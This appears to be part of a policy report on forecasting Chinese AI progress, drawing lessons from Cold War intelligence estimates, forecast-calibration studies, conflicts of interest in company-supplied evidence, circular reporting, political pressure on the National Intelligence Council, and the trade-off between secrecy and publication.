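Analysts counted weapons more accurately once they could see them. After satellites found the launch complexes, the estimated range for existing Soviet ICBMs narrowed quickly, and a later estimate in the Office of the Historian's collection gives 205 to 235 launchers for mid-1964. But Albert Wohlstetter, an American strategist, showed in 1974 that for much of the 1960s the agencies underestimated how many launchers the Soviets would build next. Analysts could see from photographs what was already under construction, but they couldn't tell what Soviet leaders would order in three years. At Lop Nor, they saw the site clearly and still misjudged when China would hold its first nuclear test.

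Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs came earlier than intelligence analysts expected, while Soviet ICBMs came later and in smaller numbers. They underestimated a rival's pace when they believed it lacked an essential material, and overestimated it when they assumed the rival would build as many weapons as it could. Analysts of Chinese AI could easily make both mistakes, by treating a chip shortage as an absolute limit and counting every announced data centre as finished.

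Some forecast dates were accurate, especially when something physical limited the pace. The September 1961 forecast was right because launch sites took about two years to build. In their 1965 paper on China, analysts thought the country was unlikely to have an intercontinental missile capability before 1970, and it did not fly an ICBM to full range until 1980. But in the same paper they thought a deliverable hydrogen bomb was unlikely for several years, and a Chinese bomber dropped one in a test in June 1967, less than two and a half years later.

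Analysts misjudged purpose when they relied on a purchase that had two possible uses, most clearly in the case of Iraq's aluminium tubes. They judged purpose fairly well for the Soviet biological programme and Iran, even though much of the equipment was dual-use, because they also had other evidence, such as a military clean-up around a closed compound or officials' private notes. For AI, the equivalent of those notes would be records of what a company trained on its chips.

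Dissenters were not reliably right either. The Energy Department was right about the tubes, but the Air Force was repeatedly wrong about Soviet missiles. The Energy Department had relevant technical experience, while the Air Force argued largely that the evidence was still to be found, and stood to gain if the threat was judged to be larger. An agency's expertise, evidence and incentives are better reasons to trust or doubt its dissent than how strongly it objected.

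### How accurate forecasts are on average

Measuring how often analysts are right requires a large set of forecasts that includes routine ones, not just a few famous cases. David Mandel and Alan Barnes's *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014) examined 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, mostly about the Middle East and Africa.

They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives 80 percent to something that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.64. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets 0.25.

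The Canadian analysts averaged about 0.07, which is very good. Senior analysts did better than junior ones. When the probabilities were off, the analysts had mainly been too cautious, so events they called likely happened even more often than forecast. They were more cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

A newer study, Jeffrey Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), found the opposite fault, heavy overconfidence. It examined more than 60,000 probability judgments by nearly 2,000 national security officials from NATO countries and their partners. When the officials gave a statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 percent of the time. The two results are compatible because Friedman's officials answered set questions quickly and alone, while the Canadians were specialists who mostly chose what to forecast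 and whose managers reviewed their reports. An NIE is more like the Canadian reports, although its readers may have more in common with Friedman's officials.

Neither study gives much evidence about whether analysts can foresee a rival's first atomic bomb, or its AI equivalent. Suppose an agency makes 990 routine forecasts with an average score of 0.05, and 10 forecasts about new technology in which it gives a 90 percent chance to something that does not happen. Each of those 10 scores 0.81. They raise the overall average only from 0.050 to 0.058, which still looks excellent, although the agency was badly wrong on all 10 of the forecasts that mattered most.

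There are too few technical forecasts for scoring them separately to help much. If an agency gives ten such events an 80 percent chance each and seven happen, it may be well calibrated, or it may have been overconfident about events that had an even chance. Seven out of ten is only about 1.7 times as likely if each event had an 80 percent chance as if each had a 50 percent chance. Analysts who forecast elections and coups also get frequent results to learn from, whereas those who worked on Soviet biological weapons waited more than a decade to find out how wrong they had been about the scale of the program.

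The old estimates add little to the track record because most use phrases such as "on balance" without giving a probability. AI would provide more forecasts to score. Several open-weight models come out each year, so agencies could forecast when one will reach a given test score and soon have dozens of results. They could become very good at this and still miss a secret military project, just as the analysts who could count Soviet missile launchers in the 1960s failed for years to see the size of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organization.

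## Who supplies the evidence and who can check the estimate

American companies hold much of the best evidence on Chinese AI. Anthropic and OpenAI can see who queries their models, and Nvidia has the sales records and serial numbers of its chips. These companies also stand to gain or lose money from what the government concludes.

Rhodium Group describes a dispute over US export controls. Anthropic, which has reported large-scale distillation by Chinese companies, and many China hawks argue that Washington has limited time to use its lead in compute and should tighten the controls. Tighter controls would also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, and his allies argue that tighter controls would only push China to make its own chips. Nvidia could sell more chips if the controls were loosened.

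Both sides may be sincere. The hawks' policy would cost American companies Chinese revenue, and some of its supporters are willing to slow their own work too. But a sincere company can still notice evidence for its view more readily than evidence against it.

| Supplier | Evidence it can provide | What it could gain | A possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI developers | Logs of suspicious accounts | Tighter controls on competitors | Outside review of the complete logs |
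| Chip sellers | Sales records and site inspections | Looser controls and more sales | Unannounced inspections by officials |
| Chinese AI developers | Test scores and technical papers | Customers and investors | Independent tests of released models |

### Weighing an interested source

A claim that suits the company making it is weak evidence. Suppose analysts start at even odds that distillation greatly improved a certain Chinese model. The American developer whose model was the source would say so with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.6 if it were not. Its statement raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6), or about 61 percent. The Chinese developer would rarely admit it, perhaps with probability 0.3 if it were true and 0.02 if it were not. An admission would raise the probability to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.02), or about 94 percent.

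Analysts can also break a company's claim into parts. Anthropic can count suspicious accounts fairly reliably. Deciding which Chinese company ran them takes more judgment, and Anthropic cannot tell from its logs how much that company's next model improved. The further a claim goes beyond what the company observed, the more the company's interests can affect it.

Selective reporting is probably a bigger problem than false figures. A developer can mislead analysts without lying by reporting real accounts from only its worst month. Analysts should therefore ask for complete logs from a period they choose.

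In 2025, the National Intelligence Council openly weighed evidence from sources with a stake in what they said, though the subject was not AI. The Trump administration wanted to use the Alien Enemies Act to deport members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, and its legal case depended on whether Venezuela's government directed the gang. Detained migrants had told American interviewers that some officials did. According to CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, most agencies discounted these statements because the detainees had an incentive to incriminate others. The FBI found the statements more credible and recorded a partial dissent.

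The Council's memo of 7 April 2025 included half a page on how analysts evaluated the law enforcement sources. It also listed developments that might change their minds, such as weapons transfers. An estimate on AI could treat company evidence in the same way.

CSIS adds that agencies tend to overvalue the intelligence they collect themselves, which may help explain the FBI's dissent. An agency that works with American AI developers every day could similarly come to overvalue the developers' reports.

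The government's lawyers were less careful than the Council. In ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants’ Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), lawyers for people facing deportation complained that the government had relied heavily in court on an FBI assessment without submitting the contrary view of 17 other agencies. The ACLU was arguing for its clients, and "contrary" slightly overstates the disagreement, since the FBI agreed with much of the memo. Still, a judge who saw only the FBI's view would not have known that most agencies distrusted the evidence behind it.

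### Closer ties between agencies and companies

Section 701 of U.S. Senate bill S. 4615 would have the National Security Agency run a three-year pilot to share intelligence with AI companies. The pilot would cover foreign efforts to misuse, steal or sabotage American AI, including attempts to extract a model's abilities to copy them.

A company could take part only if it also served an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. Every participant would therefore be a government contractor with a reason to please its customers. The NSA could not favour one eligible company over another, but that rule would not protect a start-up without such contracts.

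Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit malicious foreign activity, so a company that quoted it while lobbying for export controls would break the rules. Before the pilot ended, the NSA would have to report to the intelligence committees on the pilot's effectiveness, safeguards and participants. The bill does not expressly require the NSA to check the accuracy of what companies told it.

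Developers already have other ties to the government. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing advanced models, according to the government-relations firm ML Strategies.

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post, citing one current and two former US officials, reported that a new CIA unit was giving American AI companies top-secret intelligence to help them keep their lead over China. Stan (2026), in *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs*, writes that the briefings cover where Beijing is advancing or struggling and which American technologies Chinese spies are targeting. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the Post could not confirm which companies took part or how detailed the material was. The Post disclosed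 that it has a content partnership with OpenAI.

TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the CIA declined to comment and that the companies either declined or did not respond. A current official said that Congress had been told.

The briefings appear to conflict with earlier policy. In 2014, President Obama banned intelligence collection meant to give American companies an advantage. President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance repeated that collecting foreign trade secrets for this purpose was "not a legitimate objective". The CIA would not explain how the briefings fit with Biden's order. One possible explanation is that these orders restrict only the reasons for collecting information, and the CIA may have collected this material for national security reasons before sharing it.

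The CIA set a precedent for sharing intelligence with companies during the Cold War, when it stole Soviet weapons plans and passed them to American defence contractors. But those contractors were designing weapons to beat Soviet ones, whereas today's AI developers also compete with Chinese companies for ordinary customers.

Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied on 9 December that China was "gravely concerned". Xinhua's *Relevant parties should join hands to ensure AI development* (2026) reports that she accused American agencies of mischaracterising competition as a security issue and stealing other countries' trade secrets. She also said China would protect its companies' legitimate interests. Her reply suited Beijing, which faces similar accusations, and the published accounts of it give no information about how advanced Chinese AI is.

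The CIA unit could improve an estimate if American AI companies also gave it information. Their engineers could tell analysts that a supposed Chinese breakthrough was implausible, or describe work the companies had not yet released. However, the news reports describe intelligence going only to the companies. The unit also has a reason to present the race as close, because a large American lead would make its briefings less necessary.

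### How a company's claim can return as a finding

Intelligence officers call it circular reporting when one claim reaches them by several routes and looks like several claims. Suppose an American developer tells the NSA that it suspects a Chinese company of copying its model. The NSA reports the suspicion in a bulletin without naming the developer. The CIA reads the bulletin and tells the developer that the Chinese company is copying American models. The developer then tells a congressional committee that officials share its suspicion, and the committee publishes the statement. A National Intelligence Estimate could now cite the developer, the bulletin and the committee, although all three depend on the developer's original suspicion.

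One report that is twice as likely to appear if a claim is true as if it is false raises the claim's probability from 50 to 67 percent. Three independent reports of this kind would raise it to 89 percent, but three copies of one report leave it at 67 percent. Analysts who missed the copying would write "very likely" instead of "likely".

Section 701 would make this mistake easier. It counts companies' own observations and "emerging concerns" as threat information and lets the NSA arrange exchanges among several companies. It also requires procedures to remove sensitive details, which may include where a claim came from, before the NSA shares intelligence.

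Public accusations can also look independent when they rest on the same evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of distillation in February 2026, and three US agencies did so in September. The agencies' advisory is partly independent confirmation only if they had evidence besides the companies' logs, such as messages intercepted from a Chinese laboratory. A National Intelligence Estimate should include whether they did.

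The China AI Power Report Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would let officials consult private industry and would also direct them to reuse existing intelligence products where practicable. A company's claim could therefore enter the report twice, once from the company and once through an intelligence product that relied on it. The bill does not guard against this, but analysts can record who first made each claim and check how much of the evidence would remain without that source.

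### Pressure on the analysts

The Venezuela memo also shows how political pressure can reach the Council. The Council first delivered its assessment in February 2025, and the New York Times reported the conclusion in March. Days later, Joe Kent, the acting chief of staff to Director Tulsi Gabbard, told the Council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment. In April he reportedly wrote that it needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", meaning Gabbard and the president.

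CSIS points out that the request could have had an innocent reason, because officials had interviewed more migrants since February. Policymakers often ask analysts to review their conclusions, and this becomes improper when they press for a particular answer. Kent's reported concern about how critics might use the document is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Gabbard's office called the New York Times story about the emails "false and fabricated". The Council largely kept its conclusion.

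The government released a redacted version of the memo on 5 May 2025. About a week later, Gabbard dismissed the Council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Each had more than 25 years of intelligence experience (Klepper, 2025, *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief*). Gabbard's office said she had fired them because they opposed Trump, but it gave no examples. It also said she was working to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence.

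The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials* relays a Fox News report that Collins was associated with a former CIA deputy director who had signed a letter casting doubt on the discovery of Hunter Biden's laptop. That association is weak evidence of bias in Collins's own analysis. In *Letter from Ranking Member Himes to DNI Regarding NIC* (2025), Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, asked Gabbard for evidence. He said publicly that without it, analysts could only conclude that their jobs depended on supporting the president's agenda.

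Gabbard also moved the Council from the CIA's buildings to her own office's. That office then shrank under Bill Pulte, who became acting director in 2026. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that Pulte had removed roughly 50 career and political staff within days. Outside the Beltway (2026) gave a much higher figure in its headline, *Hundreds Purged From Office of Director of National Intelligence*.

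Cuts at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence reached an important coordination function, and staff on loan from other agencies were believed to have returned to their home agencies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Director of National Intelligence office cuts reach key coordination function*). Losing them could weaken an NIE, because they know what their agencies have collected and whom to ask about it.

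A smaller office is not by itself a sign of political interference, since the Senate Intelligence Committee also wants to abolish several of the office's posts and councils, though not the National Intelligence Council. But some former insiders and commentators see a political purpose. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, former CIA official O'Neill (2026) took Pulte's appointment as a sign that the office might be serving a more political function. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) argues that firings and revoked security clearances are teaching analysts to keep quiet.

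Self-censorship is hard to prove because an analyst who leaves out an unwelcome judgment may create no record of it. On AI it is also hard to guess which judgments would be unwelcome, because in 2026 the administration loosened its policy on selling H200 chips to China and later restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips. Analysts might therefore feel pressure to exaggerate Chinese progress or to play it down, and readers cannot correct for a bias without knowing its direction. Inspectors general and the intelligence committees could look for such bias by comparing early drafts with the final text and asking why a dissent had disappeared.

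### What outsiders can check

The public usually sees no more than an NIE's key judgments. For several weeks in 2025, it had only a newspaper's account of a leak on Venezuela and a senior Justice Department official's statement that the account was inaccurate. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *FOIA win by FPF undermines new DOJ policy on journalists and sources* (2025) reports that a public records request then obtained the memo itself, which confirmed the newspaper's account. A similar request could not obtain anything a company had shared through the NSA pilot, because section 701 of the bill exempts that material from disclosure.

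Leaks are a poor substitute for publication because the leaker chooses what to leave out. The unnamed officials who have described secret intelligence on Megaspeed had that choice. A Director who declassifies one helpful paragraph can mislead readers in the same way. Section 307 of S. 4615 would require the Director to notify the intelligence committees of certain declassifications, so the committees could at least compare the released part with the rest.

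A classified annex is even harder to test. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report on S. 4615 has one, which any senator may read under the committee's rules. But a senator who doubted a figure in an annex on Chinese chips could not simply show it to a chip engineer, who might see at once that it was based on too high a yield. That mistake can inflate the estimate of a factory's output several times over, and it could go unnoticed if nobody with the right experience had access to the annex.

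Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* reports that the House Intelligence Committee has complained of significant intelligence spending that the agencies do not document in their budget materials. The complaint concerns money rather than analysis, but it suggests that even legislators with full access cannot assume they have seen the full record.

Husted and Warner's China AI Power Report Act would put some facts in the open. The whole report would be unclassified apart from an optional annex, and three things could not go only into the annex:

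- the number of AI chips that leading Chinese companies made in the previous year;
- projected chip production for the next year, with the factories responsible;
- how far Chinese chips, models, chip-making tools and humanoid robots have spread abroad.

Even for the items on this list, the bill would let officials withhold a figure to protect sources and methods. The list leaves out diverted chips, state funding and the Party's goals, so the answers people argue about most could all go in the annex.

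The production figures would at least allow a simple test. The Secretaries would write four annual reports, so readers could compare each of the first three projections with the next year's count. If officials projected 300,000 chips and later counted 290,000, their method would look sound, provided the count was right.

Research groups offer another check. Epoch AI published the assumptions behind its estimate of chip smuggling, so a reader who thinks that half of all smuggling becomes known, rather than a quarter, can recalculate and get roughly half the total. Outsiders can also rerun CAISI's public tests on open-weight models.

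These groups have views and funders too. CNAS, for example, presented its smuggling estimate in a paper that urged stronger enforcement. But sceptics can check published calculations without trusting the people who made them. If an NIE's figure differed greatly from the published ones, a committee could ask whether the agencies had better evidence or had made a mistake.

### The case for secrecy

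Agencies keep estimates secret mainly to protect their sources. If an NIE gave the exact share of a Chinese factory's chips that worked, the factory's managers could list the few people who knew the figure. Publishing which fraudulent accounts American companies had detected would show Chinese developers which methods still worked. If the agencies admitted they knew nothing about a certain laboratory, that would also be useful to Beijing.

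Secrecy can also encourage honesty. Companies are more likely to hand over embarrassing or commercially valuable records if their competitors cannot read them, which is a good reason for the exemption in section 701. Analysts may write more frankly when their work will not immediately become public. The reported pressure on the Venezuela assessment came after its conclusion leaked, and the complaint was reportedly that the document might be used against the president. If assessments were routinely published, officials could have the same motive to apply pressure each time.

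These arguments support keeping some information secret, but not all of it. The Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into the Venezuela leak, yet the government released most of the first page of the memo less than seven weeks after the New York Times story. The redactions could protect particular sources while leaving the main judgment readable.

Section 701 suggests a similar method for sharing intelligence with companies, the "tear line", which separates a less sensitive summary from the secret text above it. The agencies could publish the probabilities and definitions in an NIE on AI, and a range for each main assumption, such as the share of chips that work, without revealing how they learned them. This would be fairly safe for chip production, where outsiders already publish estimates. It would be much riskier for a judgment about the leaders' intentions that relied on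 one source in Beijing, because even a vague public summary might identify that person.
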